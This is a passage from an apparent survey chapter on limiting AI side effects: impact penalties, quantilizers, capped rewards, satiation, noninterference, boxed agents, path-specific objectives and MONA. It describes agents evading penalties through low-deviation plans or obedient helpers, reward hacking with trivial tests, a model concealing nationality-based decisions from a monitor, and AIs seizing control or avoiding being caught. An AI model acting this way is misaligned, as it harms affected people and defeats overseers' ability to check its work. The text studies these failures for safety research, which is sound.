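The same policy also maximizes a reward with a penalty:

$$E[R(s)] - \frac{p}{1-p}\; E\big[V^*_R(s^{\varnothing}) - V^*_R(s)\big]$$

where $s^{\varnothing}$ is the state after following some default policy, such as doing nothing. So p/(1 − p) plays the part of λ. If the designer is likely to take about 100 steps to correct the agent, p is 0.01 and the weight is about 0.0101. If the correction should come within about two steps, the weight is 1. Keeping options open matters more when the agent will need them soon.

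This gives λ a meaning, but the formula has no absolute value, so an agent that *gains* abilities scores higher. The theorem therefore supports collecting more options as much as preserving existing ones. Plan B would leave the controller with extra water and power, which would help with many tasks it might receive later. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent seeking such power might prevent people from correcting it. They also say they haven't derived AUP or any other existing method from the theorem.

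They checked whether AUP scores well by the theorem's standard. In 1,000 trials, they revealed a random reward function after ten steps and compared AUP with an unpenalized agent. AUP did better in 78% of trials in the crate grid, but only 49% in the grid with a person to avoid. They couldn't explain the difference.

### Setting λ for the tank

Using the deviations from the street-pressure example, the two plans score

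$$A:\; 0.99 - 0.01\lambda \qquad\qquad B:\; 0.9999 - 0.5\lambda$$

Plan A wins when 0.49λ is more than 0.0099, so λ must exceed about 0.0202. λ must also stay below 99, because doing nothing scores 0 and the controller otherwise won't fill the tank at all. Any weight between these limits gives the right result, and the upper limit is about 4,900 times the lower one.

It depends heavily on which plans exist and what success is worth.

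| Change to the example | λ must exceed | λ must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0202 | 99 |
| Plan B deviates by 0.02 | 0.99 | 99 |
| Plan B deviates by 0.0101 | 99 | 99 |
| Plan A succeeds only 40% of the time | 1.22 | 40 |
| Success is worth 1,000 points | 20.2 | 99,000 |

No weight works in the third row. If the controller found a version of Plan B that deviated by less than 0.01, it would prefer that version to Plan A at every λ. A stronger search can defeat the penalty by finding a way to seize the water that scores very low on the measure, even if seizing it is no more useful than before. An author who sets λ to 0.5 based on the first row is safe only until the controller finds the plan in the second row.

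The last row is a problem for anyone who reuses a weight. A designer who raises the reward for success a thousandfold, because tonight's tank matters more than usual, in effect divides λ by a thousand. If the penalty has an upper limit and the task reward does not, a large enough gain will outweigh the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore ask for a bounded task score whose maximum is fairly easy to approach.

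Turner and colleagues make the AUP penalty less dependent on units in their small grids by dividing it by the agent's total auxiliary ability if it did nothing. This also sets an upper limit on the penalty's weight, λ. Finishing the task in those grids ends the episode and removes every auxiliary ability, so the agent's reward for finishing is 1 − λ, and it never finishes if λ is above 1. Too high a weight also caused failure in SafeLife, where the agent stopped moving altogether.

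A natural way to choose λ is to start with a value so large that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that one step down might skip the whole safe range, and Lindner and colleagues point out that this can happen with any fixed step size. The safe range may also be empty. Suppose Plan A, the ordinary plan, is quite disruptive and deviates by 0.4, while Plan B deviates by 0.403. The controller does nothing until λ falls to about 2.48, then switches to Plan B. It never chooses Plan A, because A beats B only when λ is above 3.3, where doing nothing beats both. Someone lowering λ would therefore get no warning before the switch to Plan B, however slowly they went.

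### Adjusting λ during use

Overman and Bayati avoid guessing the weight by changing it as the agent works. They also generalize AUP's penalty. In place of auxiliary rewards, they use a panel of *overseers*, each of which is any rule $q_i$ that gives a score to an action. The penalty for action a in state s is the total difference from the scores of a fallback action $a_0$:

$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\big|$$

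After each step, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 (no harm) and 1, and updates the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here α is the average loss that the designer will tolerate and η is the step size. Harm raises λ, and every harmless step lowers it a little. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first T steps is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{T}$$

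where $\bar\lambda$ is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the fallback. It is the largest ratio of score gained to penalty incurred, much like the ratio that gave 0.0202 for the tank. With α = 0.05, η = 0.1, a starting weight of 0 and $\bar\lambda$ = 1, the bound is 0.16 after 100 steps and 0.061 after 1,000. It holds even if an adversary picks the situations.

The proof requires that the fallback be harmless and that each other action be scored differently from the fallback by at least one overseer. The system also has to observe the harm, because unnoticed damage lowers λ just as a harmless step does. The guarantee covers only the average, so a controller that cut off the neighbours at noon one day in twenty would still meet an α of 0.05. Because λ keeps falling after harmless steps, the method tends to relax until something goes wrong again. This may be fine for small,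 frequent, repairable mistakes, but Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes.

### Every act changes everything slightly

Running a pump moves air molecules, and their effects spread. If the description of the world is fine enough, no cell is possible both with the controller on and with it off. Adding up the changes in probability then gives every plan the highest possible deviation. Taking the largest single change doesn't help, because at that level of detail it depends only on how concentrated the probabilities are, not on how much the plan matters. Armstrong and Levinstein's answer is to use coarse variables, so that it doesn't matter if the atoms that make up a president are slightly to the left of where they would have been.

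Chaos can amplify small differences until they appear even in a coarse description of the world. In one example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Because the voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, they vote for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. A different president is a large change under any coarse description, but it seems wrong to call the breakfast high-impact, because countless other small things could also have swung the vote.

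The proposed solution is to compare probabilities in advance rather than outcomes. If Alice's chance of being elected was 50% whatever the AI served, the deviation is 0. If the AI foresaw the effect of apricots and served them to get Alice elected, her chance rose to nearly 100% by the AI's own estimate, and the deviation is about 0.5. The measure can therefore distinguish accidental effects on the election from deliberate ones.

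But the reply works only if the agent can't predict much. Suppose running the pump at eleven happens to cause rain next month, and running it at five past eleven doesn't. A controller that can't foresee this gives rain a 30% chance either way. One that can foresee it finds a large deviation unless the time it chooses happens to produce the same weather as not running the pump. Lindner and colleagues suggest averaging over all the disturbances that don't come from the agent, so that next month's rain depends on many other things too. They don't want to limit forecasting instead, because an agent needs it to avoid real side effects. Averaging would help unless the agent knew those other things as well. In 2021 they knew of no impact penalty that used the idea, although SafeLife's scoring is related.

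### Power in the hands of a helper

Attainable utility measures what *the agent* could do, so an agent may be able to keep its own abilities constant while something it has built becomes powerful.

Suppose one auxiliary reward is for controlling the street's water, and the controller could collect 0.2 of it unaided. If it builds an obedient helper with access to the mains, it could collect 0.9, so the measure records a change of 0.7. If it instead builds a helper that obeys just enough of its orders to keep that figure at 0.2, the measured change is 0. That helper can then carry out Plan B on its own, as long as it leaves the controller's attainable scores unchanged. Relative reachability and future tasks have the same loophole, because they too depend on what the agent itself could reach.

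This follows from the formulas and has little to do with the agents in the gridworld and SafeLife tests, which could not build a helper. A strong optimizer might be able to. With several auxiliary rewards, it would have to balance all of them at once, which is harder, but optimizers are good at that sort of problem.

An author could count the helper's abilities as the controller's own, but that requires a rule for recognizing helpers, and the hired contractor who could serve as a backup would be just as hard to classify here. Another option is to measure what the neighbours can still do, as Klassen and colleagues' planner does, because they can no longer take baths whoever turns the valve. Comparing coarse descriptions would also detect the missing water, but it might not detect a powerful, idle helper.

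Armstrong and Levinstein also worry about the AI calculating the penalty with its own probability estimates, because a change to the part that produces them would change the penalty. They aren't fully reassured by the argument that an AI committed to low impact would keep its measure intact. A carelessly written penalty might refer to "the output of that box over there", which the AI could alter.

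### Which changes are bad

Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI running a chemical plant, with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. If one reaction gives off 10 kg of oxygen and another gives off 1 kg of poison for the same output, the AI picks the one that gives off poison. Tuning the penalty's weight, λ, doesn't help, because a higher weight favors the poisonous reaction even more, until the plant shuts down. The penalty also discourages good side effects. If the AI found a free way to capture carbon dioxide, that would count as a deviation too.

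Measures based on ability count what the *agent* can do, so they may miss the harm from poisoned air that stops people from doing all sorts of things but leaves a machine working well. With random auxiliary rewards, nothing marks a poisoned river as worse than a rearranged warehouse. Turner and colleagues suggest using a few rewards related to the job instead. For example, designers could first train a factory robot to handle vases, clean and make widgets, then penalize it for anything that affected those activities. Krakovna and colleagues similarly propose weighting states by how much people value being able to reach them.

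Both suggestions put human values back into a penalty that was attractive because nobody had to write them down. How much this matters depends on how accurate the values must be. A rough list of auxiliary goals is easier to write than a complete account of what people want, and a penalty can tolerate some irrelevant entries but can't make up for missing ones. Lindner and colleagues also suggest that the AI respond to a high deviation by asking the designer, rather than by subtracting it as a penalty. The plant's AI would then describe the two reactions and let a person choose. This seems the better use of a crude measure, at least when someone has time to answer and can understand the question.

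### The resemblance to minimal change

Logicians had already tried to predict what an action does by identifying the smallest change. Low-deviation penalties have two of the same difficulties.

One problem is that the measure depends on the vocabulary of the description. Winslett's newspaper ended up on a duct because of how the description listed the facts, and a penalty can go wrong in the same way. In the row of four squares, one push has a relative reachability of 1/6. If the description records only whether the crate is at the end of the row, the same push changes nothing recorded, and the measure is 0. Using billions of variables makes such gaps rarer, but somebody still has to pick them.

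The other is insensitivity to causal direction. In the circuit with two switches, minimal change didn't settle whether the light would come on or switch 2 would open, since each adds one change. A measure that counts changed variables also scores these outcomes equally. In a forecast, switch 2 opening is only a mistake, but an agent with access to both switches can open it to stop the light from coming on, and the measure penalizes this no more than letting the light come on.

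Researchers in both fields have tried to fix this problem using causation. McCain and Turner required every change to have a cause. Lindner and colleagues suggest drawing a causal graph of the task and treating whatever follows from the goal as intended, so that the agent doesn't try to undo it. On its own, this method would also count the self-copying pink paint as intended.

The analogy has limits. Minimal change compares the world before an action with the world after it, whereas a do-nothing baseline excludes changes that would have happened anyway. A penalty that uses such a baseline therefore contains some causal information, even if its deviation measure contains none. The older logic also has no real counterpart to reachability or attainable utility, because it compares facts rather than abilities. In that logic, the action's direct effects are fixed and only the rest of the world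 has to be worked out, while an agent with a penalty can give up the goal or accept a large change to achieve it.

The most important difference for someone writing a penalty is how mistakes are discovered. A logician who predicts that switch 2 will open by itself can close switch 1 and see the light come on. A penalty makes no predictions, so no such experiment can refute it, and people discover that it is wrong only when they dislike what the agent did. Unlike a real circuit, an optimizer with a penalty also tends to end up in states that look like small changes because of the vocabulary used to describe them, and the better it searches, the more such states it will find.

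## Making the optimizer search less hard

A better search finds more ways around a penalty, so an author might limit the search instead of changing the goal. Accepting any plan that is good enough isn't a reliable limit, because Plan B, which seizes the neighbours' supply, is also good enough. Other proposals restrict how the optimizer picks among plans, or give it a reward that runs out.

### Sampling from trusted plans

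In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, an agent that picks at random among plans that are both ordinary and fairly good. It works in four steps:

1. Start with a trusted probability distribution γ over plans, such as the plans a competent technician might follow, each weighted by how likely the technician is to follow it.
2. Rank the plans by expected score.
3. Keep plans from the top of the ranking until their probabilities under γ add up to q.
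4. Pick one of the kept plans at random, in proportion to γ.

At q = 1 the agent imitates the technician. As q shrinks towards 0, it approaches a maximizer that considers only plans the technician might follow. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the institute where Taylor worked, describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

The kept plans have a total probability of q under γ, so the last step divides each one's probability by q to make the total 1. Every other plan gets probability 0. If Q(a) is the chance that the quantilizer picks plan a, then Q(a) is never more than γ(a)/q. Now let c(a) be the harm that plan a does, which may be something nobody thought to write down. As long as c is never negative,

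$$E_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a) = \frac{E_\gamma[c]}{q}$$

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times what the technician would cause. Suppose the technician would carry out something like Plan B once in a million noons. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer would do so at most once in 10,000 noons, whereas a maximizer whose search finds Plan B would carry it out every noon.

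The size of Plan B's advantage doesn't affect this limit, because the quantilizer uses scores only to rank plans. The Boltzmann optimizer, which favours high scores more strongly as its power k grows, has no such limit. If Plan B starts with a probability of one in a million and everything else is Plan A, the ordinary way to fill the tank, then B's probability is about 2% at k = 1,000 and over 99% at k = 2,000. A comment under *Explained simply quantilizers* points out that developers who train language models on human feedback often penalize divergence from a base model. If training optimized the reward minus that penalty perfectly, it would produce a Boltzmann optimizer, with a larger k for a weaker penalty.

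No rule with the same guarantee can get a higher expected score than a quantilizer. Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, explains that if a rule gives some plan much more probability than γ does, all the hidden harm might lie in that plan. So to keep expected harm within a factor of 1/q of γ's, whatever the harm is, a rule must keep the probability of every plan a at or below γ(a)/q. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score within that limit by giving the best plans as much probability as it allows.

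*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) reports a small test of this idea on a grid of 25 tiles. The grid had one, two or four good tiles worth 0.9, and one corrupt tile that appeared to be worth 1 but was worth nothing. Two standard learning agents failed to overcome the false reward. An agent that picked at random among the tiles that looked good enough did better. With four good tiles, such an agent picks the corrupt one a fifth of the time, but with one good tile it does so half the time. The method therefore depends on good options outnumbering the bad ones that look good.

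### What the guarantee depends on

A quantilizer can find only plans that γ contains. This is fine for the tank, because technicians routinely fill tanks and even a large q leaves plenty of good plans, but it is a serious problem for tasks that people rarely manage. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers using a language model's imitation of a good person as γ. A single sample from γ is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve quantum chemistry.

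Suppose a useful new plan has a probability of nine in a million under γ, and Plan B, which scores even higher, has one in a million. To be sure of getting one or the other, the author has to set q to ten in a million, and the quantilizer then picks Plan B 10% of the time. A smaller q makes Plan B more likely. It also requires more computation, since the obvious way to approximate a quantilizer is to draw 1/q plans from γ and take the best, which takes 100 draws for q = 0.01 and 100,000 here.

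Choosing q carries another risk. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that lowering it can appear to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. Suppose a harmful plan has a probability of one in 10,000 under γ and outscores everything else. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks it once in 100 runs on average, so fifty trial runs would probably not reveal it. If good results then led the author to lower q to 0.0001, the quantilizer would pick the harmful plan every time. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point where further optimization of an imperfect objective starts to do harm, and concludes that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimization as a matter of principle. That may be right, but it doesn't tell an author which q to use.

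The proof also requires that harm is never negative. Suppose half of the technician's ordinary plans do 1,000 points of unforeseen good and the other half do 1,000 points of unforeseen harm. On average, the technician does no net harm. But a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might keep exactly the harmful half, for an average loss of 1,000 points. Carey shows that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation, with q = 1, has any guarantee. Chaos causes a similar problem for impact penalties.

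The risk accumulates with repeated use. At one chance in 10,000 per noon, the controller has up to a 31% chance of carrying out Plan B at least once in ten years, compared with about 0.4% for the technician. The probability of harms that come from a *combination* of choices can grow much faster. If an agent quantilizes ten decisions separately with q = 0.5, each choice becomes at most twice as likely as under γ, but a particular sequence of ten can become $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as likely.

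In an extreme example from Taylor, a program buys or sells one share every minute, and under γ each is equally likely. Another computer records the trades as 0s and 1s and, after a million of them, runs the result as a program. Agents that choose each trade separately could write any program this way, including a dangerous AI, without making an unusual trade. Quantilizing the whole sequence once would restore the limit of 1/q. But then a single selection of, say, the best 1% has to cover all million trades, so each trade can be only slightly better than chance.

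An agent that isn't allowed to search hard may also build one that is. MIRI's partial answer is that a quantilizer will rarely hand its task to a maximizer if doing so is very unlikely under γ, since the bound covers delegation like any other plan. This is less reassuring now than it was in 2015, because delegating to AI agents is no longer so unusual. If the technician gives one job in 50 to the most capable AI agent available, and that agent gets the best results, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may delegate every time. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds new agents.

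So most of the safety comes from γ rather than the sampling. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* includes quantilizers among the decision rules it studies, using a γ that makes every option equally likely. Such a γ contains no information about what people would normally do, so there is no reason to trust it. Nobody has an established way to obtain a better γ for a powerful system. In a discussion at Forethought, a research organisation, one participant called training a quantilizer an open problem, and the reference page *Quantilization* describes the design as more of a theoretical tool than something practical to build.

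### Rewards that run out

An author can instead limit how much the optimizer can gain. A *homeostatic* goal is to keep a quantity near a set point, as the body does with its temperature, so more is not always better. The tank's target of 99 to 101 litres already works this way. Capping the total reward also leaves an agent little to gain by exploiting it. A cap doesn't stop a maximizer from checking and rechecking its work, but most AI systems learn by trial and error and aren't perfect maximizers, so their actual behaviour is worth examining.

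Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents in a small grid game where they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Besides a reward for finishing, each agent had three "needs": to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5, could range from 0 to 1, and typically grew a little at every step until the agent relieved it. The *drive* D was the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. At each step the agent earned the amount by which D had fallen. Over an episode of T steps these amounts add up to

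$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - D_T \;\le\; 0.75$$

because every intermediate value cancels and D can't be negative. The same cap holds when later rewards count for less.

In some runs Metoyer gave the agents an extra action that set all three needs to zero. Agents without this action learned the game in 71 of 80 training runs, and agents with it learned the game in 2 of 80. In a second game, agents without the action learned in all 20 runs, and agents with it learned in none of 20. The table shows one setting of the first game in more detail.

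| Reward during training | Runs that learned the game, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Finishing only | 11 |
| Finishing and needs, no reset action | 20 |
| Finishing and needs, free reset | 1 |
| Finishing and needs, reset costs 0.01 | 3 |
| Finishing and needs, reset costs 0.1 | 20 |
| Finishing and needs, reset costs 1 | 20 |

These agents' choices stayed close to random, and they did not press the reset over and over. In the first game, they found the key in most episodes (73–92%) but rarely got the door open (14–17%), and they usually wandered until time was nearly up. In one setting, they pressed the reset less often than they would have by chance. They still collected 93–96% of the available relief.

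After the experiments, Metoyer checked whether abandoning the task maximised the reward. An episode that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75. For 200 layouts of each game, Metoyer used a search to find the shortest solution, then replayed it with the full reward, trying a reset at the start and sometimes another near the end. The best version scored at least 1.46 on every layout, about twice what the agents got. Abandoning the task was therefore not optimal on any layout checked, and the learning algorithm had failed to find a policy that earned clearly more reward.

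Metoyer's untested explanation is that even random behaviour resets the needs often enough to collect nearly all the relief. The rare reward for finishing then has to compete with a constant stream of small rewards for pressing at the right moment. This would also explain why a small penalty for each press helped so much. With a penalty of 0.1, all 20 runs succeeded, when Metoyer had predicted only 3 would.

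A stronger optimizer would finish the game but also press the reset once or twice. In a simplified version of the game, pressing the reset was worth only 0.012 or 0.048 points, depending on how fast the needs grew. That is about as small as the 0.0099 that makes Plan B attractive, so a cap on reward doesn't remove the reason to tamper with whatever measures it.

### Asking language models to hold a level

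A prompt can give a language model a set point in words, without training. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this with two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. At each step the model saw the current level, which drifted randomly, and chose how much to add. It could not subtract, so if the level was too high it had to wait. Each unit added earned a point, but once the level was more than 10 away from the set point, the model lost 10 points for every unit of difference. Each model did 10 runs of 100 steps for each task.

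Both models mostly succeeded when they had one level to hold, but with two independent levels, either model could push one far past its target while managing the other. In one run, GPT-4o mini held both near their target of 100 for several steps, then began adding growing amounts to the second: 15, 20, 25, 30, and eventually 325 in a single step. That level peaked at 10,984 above its target. The last addition earned 325 points and brought a penalty of 109,840. In another run, the model did well for 41 steps but ended with one level 227 above its target.

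Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models had started to continue the pattern of their earlier answers instead of following the instructions. The regular steps of five fit this explanation well. They also suggest that models may fall back on maximizing when uncertain. They didn't report how often each failure occurred, and both models are far weaker than those of late 2026, so we can't infer from the results how a current model would do. The results do show that a model can understand a set point and behave well for dozens of steps, yet still fail to stay near it. In these runs, as in Metoyer's, the agent scored badly on its own reward, so we couldn't have predicted its behaviour from the shape of the reward alone.

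### Satisfying cheap preferences

Training may also give an AI system preferences that nobody wrote into its goal, such as a wish for high marks from whatever grades its work. Under a 2026 proposal called *satiation*, developers would satisfy such preferences when doing so takes few resources. They would first offer the system choices between guaranteed payments and gambles to find out what it wants and how much is enough. They would then provide that amount on every task, perhaps with a small bonus for good work, unless they caught the system undermining their control.

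Suppose the system wants a reward of 1 and wouldn't trade a guaranteed 1 for anything with more than a 1% chance of getting 0. If developers reliably reward it for cooperating, seizing control makes sense only if it is more than 99% likely to work. The tank has the same protection because Plan A nearly always succeeds. Here the developers create that protection by making cooperation nearly certain to be rewarded. If the system thinks there is only a 90% chance that they will keep their promise to reward it, seizing control needs only about an 89% chance of working, so the developers' reputation for keeping promises matters a great deal.

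The proposal lists several ways it could go wrong. A satisfied system might become lazy, as a well-fed dog may ignore a trainer with treats. It might also not reveal what it wants. When Claude Opus 4.6 was offered such a deal in two conversations, it mostly denied having preferences of this kind. Satiation could even make matters worse if the system also has an ambitious aim. If 90% of its unintended motivation is a wish for reward and 10% is a wish for lasting power, satisfying the first leaves the wish for power as the main unintended influence on its behavior.

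For the tank, giving the controller its full score whenever nobody catches it disturbing the neighbours would remove Plan B's advantage of 0.0099. But the controller would then have a reason to avoid getting caught, so the neighbours' protection would depend on how well somebody was watching. The author doesn't think satiation can scale indefinitely. Once AI systems are vastly more powerful than humanity, those with unintended but easily satisfied preferences would still be at high risk of taking control, because their chance of success could exceed any threshold set by the rewards. The author thinks satiation is most useful earlier, when a system mostly wants to help and can't yet overpower its developers, but cuts corners on hard-to-check work to get a good score.

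## Removing the reason to act across the border

An impact penalty lowers the controller's score for seizing the neighbours' water. Other designs are meant to ensure that seizing it gains the controller nothing. Plan B works only if the controller can affect the neighbours' supply and the supply can affect the score. A controller that cannot affect the supply does the neighbours no harm and has no reason to try. If it can affect the supply but the supply cannot affect the score, it has no reason to seize the water, though it may still disturb the supply while doing something else.

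### No influence at all

Computer security has an exact definition of having no effect. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced it in 1982 under the name *noninterference*, and Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restates it for a machine that changes state with each action. Every action belongs to a *domain*, such as the controller or the neighbours. Take any sequence of actions α, followed by an action a with which the neighbours observe something, such as reading a pressure gauge. Let purge(α) be the same sequence without the controller's actions. The controller doesn't interfere with the neighbours if, for every such α and a,

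$$\text{output}(\alpha, a) = \text{output}(\text{purge}(\alpha), a)$$

So nothing the neighbours can observe may depend on whether the controller did anything.

There are endlessly many sequences, but a theorem reduces the work to checking single actions. Group together the states that look alike to each domain. The system is then secure if it meets these conditions:

- If two states look alike to a domain, that domain's actions give the same output in both.
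- If two states look alike to a domain, they still look alike to it after the same action in each.
- An action leaves the state looking the same to every domain that it must not affect.

An ordinary pump breaks the last condition if filling the tank lowers the street's pressure from 3.0 to 2.9 bar and the model records pressure to a tenth of a bar. If the model records only "normal" or "low", the same pump meets the condition. Every physical machine draws power and gives off heat, so it can satisfy noninterference only relative to a model that leaves out some of its effects. For example, the 1982 paper's model implicitly assumes that people get information only through the system's outputs, according to *Noninterference*, a Purdue University lecture on the paper.

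The same limit applies to real proofs. The research group Trustworthy Systems proved an information-flow property for the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel. According to the group's *Verified information flow security*, this work excludes timing channels, which carry information through the timing of events. As with separation logic, the proof covers only what the model includes.

In the workshop, total noninterference would forbid filling the tank. Rushby mainly studies a looser policy, in which one domain may affect another only through a named channel. Under such a policy, the controller could affect the neighbours only through the metered supply. But Rushby treats what the channel must do as a separate problem, so somebody would still have to make the meter limit the flow.

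### An episode that ends when the door opens

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, accept that their agent will eventually affect the outside world, but they try to ensure that it gains nothing from doing so. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it shows text, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent maximizes reward for the current episode only. Opening the door ends the episode, and all remaining steps have a reward of 0.

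The agent can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then its rewards for the episode are final. If 60 steps remain when the operator leaves, the agent loses up to 60 points, and nothing that happens outside can restore them. A deadline also makes later events worthless to the agent, but it doesn't stop the agent from using the outside world beforehand.

However, the agent acts on its beliefs about its rewards, which it has to learn from experience. At the start of each episode it adopts the most probable model of the world. Two models may fit everything it has seen, one in which the reward is what the operator typed and another in which it is the number stored in the computer, which later events outside might alter. An agent that adopted the second model would have a reason to care about those events. Cohen and colleagues therefore warn that a causal diagram with good properties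 doesn't guarantee a well-behaved agent.

Their remedy is to favour models that need little memory. If a model uses ℓ memory cells to predict what happens within an episode, its starting weight is proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where β is between 0 and 1. Keeping track of the outside world during the episode should take extra cells. With β = ½, ten extra cells divide a model's weight by 1,024. Cohen and colleagues call a model *benign* if, roughly, the rewards it predicts don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions caused in the same episode. They prove that

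$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P(\text{from some episode on, the agent's model is always benign}) = 1$$

The proof and the argument about the door rest on these assumptions:

- No information leaves the room while the door is shut.
- The true world is among the models that the agent considers.
- Any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

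The assumption about memory is the least secure. Cohen and colleagues support it indirectly, by observing that memory use grew with the size of the environment among the better agents on a public leaderboard. Nobody can run the agent in practice, either, because it must consider an enormous range of models to include the true world among them.

"Asymptotically" means that the theorem doesn't limit how late "some episode" can be, so it might be the tenth or the ten-billionth. For any particular β, the probability may be below 1. A smaller β raises the probability but lowers the true model's starting weight, so the agent may take longer to learn.

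*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later paper on the same agent, still has only an informal argument for the early period. It argues that the agent should quickly learn that an open door ends its rewards, long before it knows enough about the outside to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible for an agent that starts out knowing nothing, but a system built on a language model would already know a great deal about the outside world before it learned anything about the door.

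Even with a benign model, the agent can affect the world outside the room, because the operator leaves with its answers and may act on them, which is the point of having the agent. The agent optimizes for answers that convince the operator, so their correctness matters only as far as the operator can judge it. Because the agent is indifferent to what happens outside, it also has no reason to *prevent* harm there.

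The tank can't go in the room because filling it requires a pipe to the street, but the planning could happen there. The controller would write a plan, and the operator would rate it before anyone carried it out. The operator's opinion of the written plan would then determine the reward for Plan B, so the neighbours would depend on the operator to read it carefully.

### Leaving one path out of the score

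Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, keep the agent in the world but change how it scores its actions. A small causal diagram is enough to show the idea, with arrows pointing from causes to effects:

$$A \to S \to R \qquad\qquad A \to Z \to R$$

A is the agent's action and R is its reward. S is the part of the world that the agent may use, such as the workshop's own supply. Z is what Farquhar and colleagues call *delicate* state, which the agent should not use as a means, such as the neighbours' supply. By an earlier theorem, the agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a path of arrows runs from the action through that variable to the reward. Removing Z from the formula for the reward isn't enough to rule out this incentive, because Z may still affect the reward through S, as the neighbours' water can affect the tank.

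The *path-specific objective* ignores any benefit that arrives through Z. It scores an action a as if the delicate state had developed the way it would have under a default action $\bar a$:

$$\text{score}(a) = U(a,\, Z_{\bar a})$$

Suppose the default leaves the neighbours' supply alone. The controller then scores Plan B without the seized reserve, so the plan's probability of success drops by 0.0099 to 0.99, the same as Plan A's.

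The two plans now tie, so the controller still has no reason to choose Plan A, but a tie is much easier to deal with. A rule that breaks ties in favour of leaving things alone can now protect the neighbours, which it couldn't do before. An impact penalty would now work at any weight above zero that still lets the controller act, whereas in the street-pressure example it needed a weight above 0.0202.

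Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects the 10 points. An agent using the method scores the short way as if the person were still there, so it takes the long way.

If the agent has a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes pushes the person into the river by accident. It then deliberately takes the short route, because the person is no longer blocking it. It averages 1.43 points, or 0.9 if each push also loses 11 points. Unlike a penalty on change, the method gives the agent no reason to hold the world still or undo what it has done, and no reason to help the person out of the river.

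Plan C shows more clearly that an agent can cause an effect without having an incentive to. No causal path runs from the flooded cellar to the reward, so the path-specific objective has no path to remove, and the plan still floods the cellar.

Something similar happened in Farquhar and colleagues' simulation of a system that recommends articles, in which they treated users' preferences as delicate. Averaged over 100 runs, the new objective slowed the drift in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but it didn't stop the drift. Simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat. Accurate recommendations changed them faster because they repeated the same topics. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues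 consider stability hard to prove.

Whoever writes the goal must also decide what counts as delicate, draw the causal diagram and choose the default, which brings back the difficulties of choosing a baseline. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone cannot in general determine the path-specific effect. Determining it requires a simulator or further assumptions about how the world works.

### Training one step at a time

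Seizing a reserve usually takes several steps. The controller has to gain access to a valve before it can use the water. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error on rewards, gives the early step credit for what it makes possible later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that credit. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary training chooses the action at step i to maximize

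$$r_i + \gamma\, r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

while MONA maximizes only

$$r^I_i + r^A_i$$

Here $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is *approval*, an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, as long as each step looks worthwhile to the overseer. Using the rule about paths, Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has an incentive to influence the immediate result of its action and that step's rewards, but not later states or rewards.

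The MONA paper compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The model was also rewarded for writing correct tests, but not for varying them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. With MONA, the model earned less of the measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. Each method had ten training runs.

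In another setting, the model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided each case from its own summary. The researchers had built the data so that the right answer matched nationality every time and cash flow 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1, so the best possible average without nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With ordinary training, the model scored higher, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in the summaries. Its score dropped sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications. With MONA, it scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference. The monitor mattered little, since ordinary training gave much the same result in one experiment where the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward.

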